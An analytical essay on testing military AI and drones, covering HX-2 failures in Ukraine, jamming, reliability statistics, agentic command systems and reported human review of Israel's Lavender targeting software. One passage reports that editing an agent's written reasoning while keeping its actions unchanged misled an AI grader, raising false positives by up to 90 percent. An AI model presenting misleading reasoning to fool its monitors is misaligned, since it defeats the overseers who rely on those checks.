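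Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front. A ministry spokeswoman told reporters that its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post. Helsing also said that Ukraine was expanding its orders, according to the headline of Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

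A reporter who joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk in March 2026 saw some of these problems. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that the motor failed to start on the first attempt because the drone could not connect properly to its ground station, which a sergeant said happens occasionally. The second launch worked, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew had to abandon the flight. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. One day with a crew cannot confirm the 25 percent figure, but it makes a complete denial of launch problems hard to accept.

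The soldiers still wanted to keep the drone because they liked its speed and agility and had seen Helsing fix an earlier product, the HF-1. The sergeant said the HF-1 had also performed poorly at first, but hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after the company acted on feedback.

By October an unnamed industry source was telling Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions and that demand was growing, especially near Donetsk, where drones that depend on Starlink satellite links could not operate. Helsing reported a "100% strike rate" from three weeks of trials in Portugal with satellite navigation jammed, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. Both sources have a commercial interest, though the HX-2 may well have improved as the HF-1 did.

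The HX-2 then passed German live-fire trials in November 2026, a year after the critical presentation. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate. The testers concentrated on the end of the flight, from the approach to the effect of the warhead. The failures reported in Ukraine occurred earlier in the flight, at the catapult and in the link to the pilot. An HX-2 could therefore do well in Germany and Portugal and still fail at launch or lose its link near Pokrovsk.

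### When a good test result goes out of date

A weapon can also pass a fair test and then stop working because the enemy has learned to counter it. American GMLRS rockets, which steer by satellite and inertial navigation, were among the most effective weapons Ukraine received in 2022, when nearly 70 percent hit their targets. The Ukrainian military told RUSI's researchers that the share fell to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025. At 8 percent, a crew needs an average of more than twelve rockets for each hit, compared with fewer than two at 70 percent. Russian jamming caused much of the decline, although getting accurate target coordinates is also difficult.

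What counted as realistic combat conditions changed within a year. No test before 2022 could have measured jamming that Russia had not yet set up, though testers could have asked how the rocket would perform without a satellite signal.

Opinions differ about Switchblade, an American drone that dives onto its target. Troops in Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that it was "not up to the job", while Jajcay recommends it to NATO armies as more precise and harder to jam than an FPV drone. Neither source gives figures. Both could be right, because Jajcay was comparing Switchblade with cheap drones that often could not take off.

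### Why some makers hold back automatic targeting

Target-recognition software has the same weakness, because the images used to train it may not resemble those it later has to process. In 2021 an experimental U.S. Air Force program identified targets correctly about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90 percent. A general responsible for the program blamed the errors on unsuitable training data (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

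Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones are in use at the front. Asked about AI targeting after an American missile hit a school in Iran, he told Livingstone that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. Aero Center therefore leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, which Matviyuk said was meant to keep civilians from being hit. Every other Ukrainian drone company Livingstone spoke to also left that decision to a human.

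His two reasons concern different mistakes. "Less than half" describes targets the software misses, which wastes drones and time but does not by itself endanger civilians. The danger to civilians comes from objects the software wrongly marks as targets, and Matviyuk gave no figure for those. Suppose an area contains 100 hidden military vehicles, and the software finds 45 of them but also marks five civilian vans. An operator who checks each marked object can reject the vans, but somebody still has to search the video for the 55 vehicles the software missed.

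The HX-2 can pick out a vehicle by itself, its pilot told DW, but it cannot tell whether the vehicle has already been destroyed. Without a person checking, it could be wasted on a wreck.

Matviyuk is not opposed to autonomy, and Aero Center is working to reduce the operator's role. He thinks automatic targeting already works in "massive offensive operations", where vehicles move in the open. On most of the Ukrainian front, anything left in the open is soon destroyed, so most of the software's targets are hidden.

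## When repeated revision can replace testing

Ukrainian soldiers' complaint that what flies in Kyiv doesn't fly in Pokrovsk suggests an argument against testing weapons before fielding them. A test range has no real enemy, so testers have to guess which frequencies Russia will jam, and a good result under last month's jamming is weak evidence about next month's. Troops who fly a drone 200 times in a week and report every fault are in effect running a large operational test, with typical users in real combat. If the manufacturer fixes those faults every week, testing the drone first might seem to add only delay.

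Much of the case for repeated revision is right. American GMLRS rockets lost most of their effectiveness in Ukraine, largely because of jamming that did not exist when the Army tested them. Specialists in military AI have also turned against one-off testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete because generative models change constantly. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have urged the Air Force to test AI throughout its life instead of in separate developmental and operational phases.

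However, none of them proposes skipping testing. Many faults, such as the dead radio receivers in Jajcay's count, are unrelated to the enemy.

Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, argued for testing because the enemy adapts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he said that rushing AI into the field to stay ahead of China is risky because troops will discover in battle that it doesn't work as intended, and "the adversary always gets a vote." Troops would then face design faults and enemy countermeasures at the same time, which makes it harder to tell what caused a failure.

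Companies that revise their products quickly also test them in every cycle. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes how leading companies build a basic version, test it, show it to users and repeat. The Pentagon has mostly tested late and slowly. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers traditionally shared their findings with a program only after the final report was signed. An army could share findings sooner without cutting any tests.

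### How use makes a product more reliable

In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed a pattern in reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as people fix its faults. When he plotted the total failures of aircraft equipment against total testing time on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains how the statistician Larry Crow and an Army analysis office, AMSAA, turned this pattern into the Pentagon's standard model, now known as Crow-AMSAA:

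N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures after t uses, λ sets the overall scale, and β describes how the failure rate changes. The rate stays constant if β is 1 and falls with use if β is below 1. The current failure rate is the slope of N(t), λβt^(β−1).

Engineers first used the model for machines that run for hours, then adapted it for items used only once, such as missiles. For a drone, t can be the number of flights. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the failure rate after 100 flights is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100^(−0.4), or about 0.048 per flight. That is about one failure every 21 flights.

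| Flights so far | Expected failures so far | Current failure rate | Time needed at 200 flights a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 21 | Half a week |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1 in 53 | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 126 | 1 in 133 | 50 weeks |
| 1.56 million | 2,600 | 1 in 1,000 | 150 years |

Progress is quick at first because common faults show up early and fixing each one makes a large difference. The remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. With these numbers, halving the failure rate always takes about 5.7 times as many flights. The last row is only an illustration, because the National Research Council's panel did not support forecasting with such models without thorough validation and doubted that they could predict reliability beyond the very near future.

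The early part of the curve is a good reason to run a short test before fielding. If the manufacturer made the first 100 flights on a range and fixed what went wrong, the crews' own first 1,000 flights would produce about 25 failures instead of 32. A pilot who makes 11 flights a day, as Spring sometimes does, could finish those 100 in nine or ten days. The test would help only with faults that appear on a range, such as bad batteries.

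### What war does to the growth curve

The curve applies when users notice failures, engineers trace the causes and fix them, and conditions stay the same. War interferes with all three, especially the stability of conditions.

The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers first test in the cold. When they fix the faults they find and then test it in the heat, the failure rate rises even though the system has fewer faults. A new kind of jamming has the same effect. After 1,000 flights, the drone in the example fails about 2 percent of the time. If Russia then starts jamming a new frequency and brings down 20 percent of the drones, the total failure rate rises to about 21 percent, which is roughly the rate at the second or third flight on the original curve.

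The earlier repairs still help, because the batteries and motors keep working, but the drone's long record no longer shows how it will perform on its next flight. Testing beforehand could have prevented the setback only if testers had thought of that frequency. Quick revision, unlike a single test, can respond to jamming on frequencies that no one anticipated.

The basic Crow-AMSAA calculation applies when engineers install fixes during the test, and delayed fixes require a different version of the model, according to ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*. Ukrainian crews may wait weeks or months for a changed radio, and they keep flying drones with the known fault until it arrives. Engineers may also leave some faults alone because a repair would cost too much or isn't feasible, and more flights will not remove those faults.

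### Why weekly releases cannot prove that a failure is rare

Some failures are so serious that an army needs to know they almost never happen. If a version of a product fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n uses without a failure, testers can rule out any p that would make that chance less than 5 percent, which means any p above about 3/n.

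After n uses without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses takes 3,000 uses of an unchanged version without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4,700 uses. The same problem is larger for self-driving cars, and *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to prove by mileage alone that catastrophic failures are rare enough.

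At 200 observed uses a week, 3,000 uses take 15 weeks. A manufacturer that releases a new version every week gets only 200 uses of each. If assessors judge each version on its own record, the bound never falls below 3/200, or 1.5 percent, however many years the product has been in service.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound. Engineers can also still find rare faults despite weekly releases. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has about an 18 percent chance of appearing in any one week, so if it persists across versions, it will appear after about five weeks on average. But until it causes a failure, the manufacturer cannot show that this week's version is free of it.

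A failure rate of 1.5 percent hardly matters for a cheap drone that may drop into a field, since Jajcay's team lost far more of its drones than that to defects. But in software that might mark an apartment block as a barracks, the same rate would mean three such mistakes in every 200 uses.

### How much evidence carries over to a new version

Fifteen weeks without a failure, each with a different version, put the versions' average failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, so a product's record keeps some value after its code changes. But one version could still have had a failure rate of 1.5 percent if the others were nearly perfect, and the sample doesn't include next week's version.

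IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They propose that assessors state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and combine that confidence with the records of both versions. The confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have made systems worse, since a repair sometimes introduces a new fault.

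A drone company that revises a product 100 times a year could measure how often a revision makes the drone less reliable. If five of the 100 did, and the company kept honest records of them, it could be roughly 95 percent confident that the next revision would not.

Old evidence can lose much of its value when conditions change, even if the product stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The paper assumes 90 percent confidence that the new season is no more dangerous, because adverse driving situations fall from 14 to 9 percent of the total, but 1,000 clean trials in the old season are still worth only about 120 in the new one. Adding more old trials eventually stops helping because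 the doubt about the change of season remains.

The inputs were assumptions chosen for illustration, so the ratio will differ elsewhere. It is probably too favorable for a drone at war, because the car moved to easier conditions, while an enemy looks for conditions in which the drone will fail. The drone also changes from week to week, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left for future work.

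Manufacturers can carry evidence forward from one version to the next by keeping the most dangerous part unchanged. A manufacturer might change a drone's radio every week but keep the same device for arming the warhead. At 200 flights a week, the arming device would have been used 3,000 times after 15 weeks, even though no version of the whole drone had flown more than 200 times. This works only if a new radio cannot interfere with the arming device, which engineers would need to check at each release.

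### What regression tests and simulation add

Engineers can also test each new version before sending it out by rerunning tests that earlier versions passed. These regression tests check whether a change has broken something. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry's separate set of test images can be used this way for target-recognition software. Automated regression tests may take only a few hours, so they fit even a weekly schedule, but they cover only the problems that somebody has already thought of.

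Officials at the Army's test command told GAO that they had built digital models of their vehicle ranges and could run far more trials on them than on the real ground, including in weather that the range did not have that day. Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure would put the failure rate in the simulation below 3 in 10,000. The rate in the field might be higher, because a simulated jammer transmits only on the frequencies its programmers chose and an enemy's jammer may use others.

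Testers who don't know what the enemy will do can partly compensate by making a test harder than real use. Salako and colleagues show why this works. Suppose a drone fails on 10 percent of flights under heavy jamming and 1 percent of other flights. If 80 percent of test flights face heavy jamming, the drone will fail in 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 percent of them. If only 30 percent of flights at the front face heavy jamming, it will fail in 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 percent of those. Because the drone fails more often in the test than it would at the front, a low failure rate in the test is reassuring.

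The reasoning no longer holds if the enemy invents a kind of jamming that makes the drone fail half the time, because the 10 percent figure then stops applying. A system that passes a hard test has some margin if the same threat grows, but it still needs revision to meet a new one.

### Systems that change without a new release

All these methods depend on knowing when the product has changed, which is no longer obvious with some AI systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how well they would work for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps, use other software and remember what they have done.

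In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of the battlefield while officers come and go. It passes on to each new officer both what sensors observed and what it inferred earlier, without distinguishing between them. These memories affect its later behaviour, but the software's version number hasn't changed since testers approved it, so nothing prompts a new test. A system like this might never complete 3,000 uses of an unchanged version, because each use can change it.

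Clearing the system's memory before every use would make testing easier, but officers want the system because it retains information from the previous watch.

Agentic systems can also give different answers to the same question, so two headquarters staffs might enter identical information and receive different plans. Testers therefore need to run the same task many times from the same starting memory to learn how much variation is normal. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several AI agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A developer who revised such a system every week could easily mistake that variation for improvement.

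Using another AI model to grade the results would save time, but an agent's written reasoning can mislead the grader. In one experiment the paper cites, changing that reasoning while leaving the agent's actions the same raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. The paper recommends such graders for exploration and for deciding what people should review, but not for certifying a system.

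They propose instead that each test result have an expiry condition and a named person responsible for it. A result might expire after a month, or once monitoring shows the system behaving outside its usual range. They also suggest checking certain high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the system can carry them out. Such a check can stay the same while the rest of the system changes, much like the drone's arming device. But the rules must be precise, and "avoid harming civilians" is much harder to express as a precise rule than "do not send this order without authorization".

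Their study reviews published methods and does not test a fielded military system, so it is unknown how well these proposals would work in combat. The study still makes it harder to argue that frequent revision solves the problem of changing AI, because some changes happen between revisions.

### Failures that nobody records

The calculations so far count a use as free of failure if nobody reported one. That is reasonable for drone crashes, because the pilot loses the video feed. But if software wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter and a missile kills that person, everything may appear to have worked, because the missile launched, hit the chosen place and exploded. For the error to be reported, someone would have to find out who the victim was, perhaps in territory the army doesn't control, and tell the people who maintain the software.

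The 3/n rule assumes that people record every failure. If they record only a share r of failures, and p is the chance of failure on each use, the chance of a *recorded* failure is r × p. After n uses with no recorded failures, the upper bound on p becomes 3/(r × n). So 3,000 uses with no recorded failures put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if people record every failure, but only below 1 in 100 if they record one in ten, and give no upper bound if they record none.

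The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Drug-safety specialists sometimes multiply the number of reported cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. This correction doesn't help an army with no recorded mistakes, because multiplying zero still gives zero. The army would have to adjust the upper bound instead, which requires an estimate of r. It can get that estimate only by looking for mistakes that nobody reported.

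Even a careful investigator may be unable to tell whether a decision was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their assumptions. The paper is about cars, but strikes raise a harder version of the same problem, because a dead person can no longer do anything that would show whether they were a fighter.

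They also show that when a log counts errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even assessors who try to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

When crews notice only one type of error, frequent revision can make the other type more common. In the earlier example, software finds 45 of 100 hidden military vehicles and wrongly marks five civilian vans. If crews complain about the missed vehicles, engineers might lower the certainty threshold for marking an object, so that the software finds 70 vehicles but wrongly marks 15 vans. The crews would report a big improvement. Unless someone also counts the vans, the company will consider the revision a success and may lower the threshold again.

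An army could collect the missing information by investigating a random sample of strikes, chosen before anyone knows how they turned out. If investigators looked into 300 strikes and could establish that none had hit the wrong person, the rate of wrong strikes would probably be below 1 percent. But the investigations would take time and require access to the places that were hit, and they would find mistakes only after people had died. Testing the software beforehand on images and records with known correct answers can reveal some of the same mistakes without hurting anyone.

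### When revision is enough

The total harm from learning through use is roughly the number of failures multiplied by the harm each one does. In the earlier example, the first 1,000 flights produced about 32 failures. Losing a $500 drone each time would cost $16,000, which is cheap for a much better product, but if each failure killed a bystander, 32 people would die. Repeated revision can therefore replace testing only when the units are cheap and their failures do little other harm.

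The product also has to be used often. At 200 flights a week, the drone completes 1,000 flights in just over a month, by which time its failure rate has reached 1 in 53. A surveillance aircraft that flies five times a week would need almost four years to complete as many.

Repeated revision can replace testing only if users can see failures and engineers can fix them quickly. If a crew makes 200 drone flights a week and a fault brings down 5 percent of them, the crew loses 10 drones when the fix takes one week and 130 when it takes 13. The fix also has to arrive before the enemy changes the conditions again. Otherwise, engineers will keep fixing problems that are out of date.

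It also matters who is harmed by a failure. Soldiers who use a faulty drone benefit from getting it early and can complain or refuse to fly it, while civilians near a target don't benefit and have no way to object. Even harm to users is acceptable only up to a point, so the Pentagon was right to test the hulls of mine-resistant trucks before sending them.

| Product or part | Cheap and often used? | Would users notice a failure? | Quick to repair? | Who bears most of the harm? | Can revision replace most testing? |
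|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link of an FPV drone | Yes | Yes, though they may mistake the cause | Often | The crew, which loses a drone | Yes, after basic checks |
| Warhead of an attack drone | Fairly | Often not | No | The crew, which needs more drones | No |
| Hull of a mine-resistant truck | No | Only when a bomb explodes | No | The people inside | No |
| Wide-area surveillance camera | No | Partly | Sometimes | Troops who rely on the picture | No |
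| Software that recommends targets | Yes | Often not, if it picks the wrong person | Often | People outside the army | No |

Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. Using a product more often won't reveal a failure that nobody can see, and being able to make repairs quickly doesn't help if engineers don't know what to repair. When a product meets most of the conditions, an army can test the part that falls short and let crews and manufacturers revise the rest.

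Repeated revision is harder to substitute for testing in software that recommends targets, because mistakes in its central task can stay hidden. Its makers may never hear about the errors that do the most harm, even though the software otherwise seems suited to fast revision because it costs little to run, may be used thousands of times, and can be changed in a day. Unless testers have caught those errors beforehand, the person who reviews a recommendation may be the last one able to stop it.

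## Human review of AI target recommendations in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person that software had marked for an air strike, and that they often checked only that the person was male. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say their rules require far more.

The dispute concerns two programs the IDF used in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender deals with people.

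Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham spoke to six anonymous intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets.

### From surveillance data to an air strike

According to these officers, the military gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which characteristics those people shared, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, with a higher score meaning the person was more likely to be a militant.

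The officers did not list the characteristics Lavender used. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender relied on signs like these, the war could have raised civilians' scores, because people fleeing bombs also move house and lose their phones.

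Someone then had to choose a threshold score. Anyone who scored above it became a potential target, and an officer briefly checked the person's sex. Officers entered the names into tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when a marked person entered the family home. Once the number of civilians the strike would kill had been estimated, the air force could bomb the house. Three of the officers said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive ones.

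Less is known about the Gospel. The IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that may have a military use. The IDF says an analyst must examine each suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An earlier investigation by +972 and Local Call, which Common Dreams says drew on seven current and former intelligence officials, described a less careful process. It reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

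### What changed after October 2023

Neither kind of software was new. The IDF says it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a Unit 8200 commander, "Colonel Yoav", said the IDF had also used a system in 2021 that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants, and that it had identified the leaders of Hamas missile squads.

The army wanted to find many more people in this war than in earlier ones. In those wars, Abraham's sources said, it bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man held such a rank, then find his address and phone number and work out when he was at home. This took a long time, but there were only a few dozen such targets. After 7 October the army decided that it could strike any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. It had not routinely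 tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who they were.

The government also wanted more strikes. In the +972 essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When he heard that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets," and told it to bring down buildings.

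By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was about three times as high.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists, which had previously been only an aid. Officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone.

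The pressure for targets continued. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. Another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen.

The army also accepted more civilian deaths than before. The sources said it had previously allowed none in strikes on low-ranking militants. One source said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 20 for each such militant, and another said 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home, and then rose again.

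Independent reporting strongly supports this part of the account. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), in the New York Times, reported that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed that day, but said its forces had still acted lawfully.

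### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects most of the rest of the officers' accounts. In its reply to the Guardian, which published the accounts alongside +972, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed militants whom the IDF could attack. It also said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one.

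A longer IDF statement from June 2024, updated in October 2026, describes the rules. A trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. A commander then decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. The commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in each strike, and may not make a single assessment for a whole category of people. The IDF says the tools make mistakes less likely because they show analysts more of the relevant information.

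| Question | Abraham's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores people and marks potential targets | Organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups |
| How do officers use it? | For junior militants, they were to treat its output much like an order | It can never be the only basis for identifying a target |
| What does a person check? | Often only that the target is male | Whether the target meets the legal definition, using independent evidence |
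| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | A fixed number for each junior militant | A separate judgement for every strike |
| Which bombs does the air force use? | Unguided ones for junior militants | Mostly precision-guided ones, and unguided ones released with care |

Some of the IDF's statements are compatible with the officers', because the IDF is mostly describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. An army can require an independent examination of each target and still give its officers so many names that each examination takes seconds. The two accounts of the bombs are also compatible, because the air force could have used guided bombs in most strikes and unguided ones on junior militants.

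The IDF's claim about prediction is harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, Colonel Yoav said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and his slides showed software rating Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, which is a way of predicting whether a person is a militant. He did not name the software, so the IDF could be right about Lavender, but by his account the military had already built and used a system of this kind. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

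### Thirty-seven thousand reviews

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. B. described this as the peak and said the number changed constantly with the threshold. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours.

A hypothetical staff of 50 army analysts, each spending ten hours a day on reviews, gives an idea of what a longer check would have required.

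| Time for each person | Total work | Time for 50 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 4 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 6 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 37 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 148 days |

As the officers say, the army could not have investigated each person the old way at this scale. But those 50 analysts could have reviewed the evidence on everyone, at half an hour per person, in a little over five weeks, and the army could have started with the people it most wanted to strike.

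If 10 percent of the 37,000 were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Spending half an hour reviewing each of the 37,000 would then have taken five hours for every person wrongly marked. If reviewers had caught only half of the mistakes, they would have spent ten hours for each person they cleared, not counting the relatives who would have been in the house. One of Abraham's sources said the army did not want to spend manpower and time checking junior militants, and that in war it had to live with the errors. Saving a life is worth ten hours of an analyst's time, even in a busy war, unless those hours would have saved more lives elsewhere.

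The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The checkers also had to decide who counted as a member of Hamas. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the scientists used the term loosely and trained Lavender partly on civil defence workers, whom he considered civilians. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

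The error rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 people with the highest scores included 1,000 mistakes, or 5 percent. For the full list of 37,000 to contain 3,700 mistakes, the next 17,000 people would have to include 2,700, or 16 percent. An officer who lowered the threshold on a slow day would add people from this less reliable group, while the approved accuracy figure stayed at 90 percent.

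The sample measured only whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but a strike on a home also depends on the person being there. Abraham reports that strikes sometimes hit homes when the target was absent, because nobody had checked in real time. If nine in ten marked people were militants and nine in ten were at home when the bomb fell, about 81 percent of strikes would reach a militant.

None of these numbers is a count of strikes or deaths. The army might never have found a marked person's home, or might have rejected the strike because too many civilians were inside. The 15,000 targets attacked by 10 November were fewer than half the 37,000 people marked, and many had nothing to do with Lavender. Multiplying 37,000 by the 15 civilians permitted for each person would give 555,000 deaths, but Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 by February 2026. That total includes people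 killed in every kind of attack, so it can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate.

### What checking for men could find

Abraham's sources said officers checked a target's sex because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so if the target was a woman, the software had probably made a mistake. An officer could usually tell the target's sex from their voice.

| Mistake | Would the check reveal it? |
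|---|---|
| A woman is using a militant's old phone | Yes |
| A militant's son, brother or another man is using it | No |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No |
| A policeman's or male rescue worker's calls resemble a militant's | No |
| A militant's sister has similar contacts | Yes |
| The right man is marked but is not at home | No |

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to someone else, such as a son, an older brother or "just a random man". The check would have missed all three cases.

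Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and that 30 of those 100 are women. Checking everyone takes about five and a half hours and removes the 30 women. That is only 11 minutes per mistake found, so the check is worth doing. But 70 of the 970 people still on the list are mistakes, all of them men who have now passed a human review. The error rate has fallen from 10 percent to about 7.

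Reviewers who look at the evidence can find mistakes that a check of the target's sex would not reveal. The Associated Press gave an example in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies* (2025). An Israeli intelligence officer described a spreadsheet labelled "finals" that was attached to several people's profiles and was the only incriminating evidence in some of their files. He noticed the mistake because he recognized the spreadsheet as a list of students taking exams.

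### What other reporters found

Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's first report was not independent confirmation. Later reporting supports parts of both the sources' version and the IDF's. An account in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. This agrees with Abraham's sources and contradicts the IDF's description of Lavender as a mere database. But the same account reports that analysts vet recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the army's list of targets, much as the IDF says. It also reports that several officers had long worried about the technology.

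This evidence does not establish how long a typical review took. The 20-second figure comes mainly from B., who described his own work on junior militants early in the war, and other officers may have taken longer. The sample check, the 90 percent result and the figure of 37,000 also rest on unnamed sources, and the IDF has not published records that would confirm or refute them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems, though it interpreted the evidence as pointing to more concern with speed than with accuracy.

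In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17 percent of the total. The military disputed the figures. The database may leave out fighters whom Israel had not identified, and it does not show which people Lavender had marked, so it provides little evidence of how well anyone reviewed Lavender's recommendations.

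The largest addition came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. One soldier described hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike knowing that a family was going about its normal life. The directors conclude that the killing of civilians was intended.

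The 24 interviewees probably include some of the six officers from 2024, so the two counts should not be added together. Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of the interviews in their earlier reports.

The IDF first replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the military. Two weeks later, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that all of the witnesses had worked only in the first. The second reply is more useful because it can be checked, but it is hard to reconcile with the first reply. If the IDF cannot tell who the witnesses are, it can only guess from their testimony which stages they worked in.

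The Guardian, which produced the film, says some witnesses took part in several stages, including final approval. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the newspaper says it compared their testimony with leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes. The IDF also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026).

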